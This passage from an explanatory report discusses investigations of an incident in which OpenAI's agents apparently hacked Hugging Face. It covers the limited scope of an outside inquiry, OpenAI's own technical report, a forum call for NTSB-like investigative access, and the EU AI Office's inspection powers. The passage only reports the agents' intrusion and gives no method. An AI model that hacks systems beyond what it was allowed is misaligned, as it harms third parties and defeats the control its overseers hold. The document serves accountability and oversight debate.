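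The agreed questions left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the 91-page outside report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, checked its key findings and helped identify changes. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

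A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as America's National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and wanted a law to require this if companies refuse.

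The EU's AI Office now has some of that access on paper. For the AI systems the Office supervises, the Omnibus lets officials enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff, appoint outside experts and order the company to keep documents. But they may use what they find only for the purposes of the AI Act. They could establish that a company broke a rule without having any duty to work out why the model behaved as it did.
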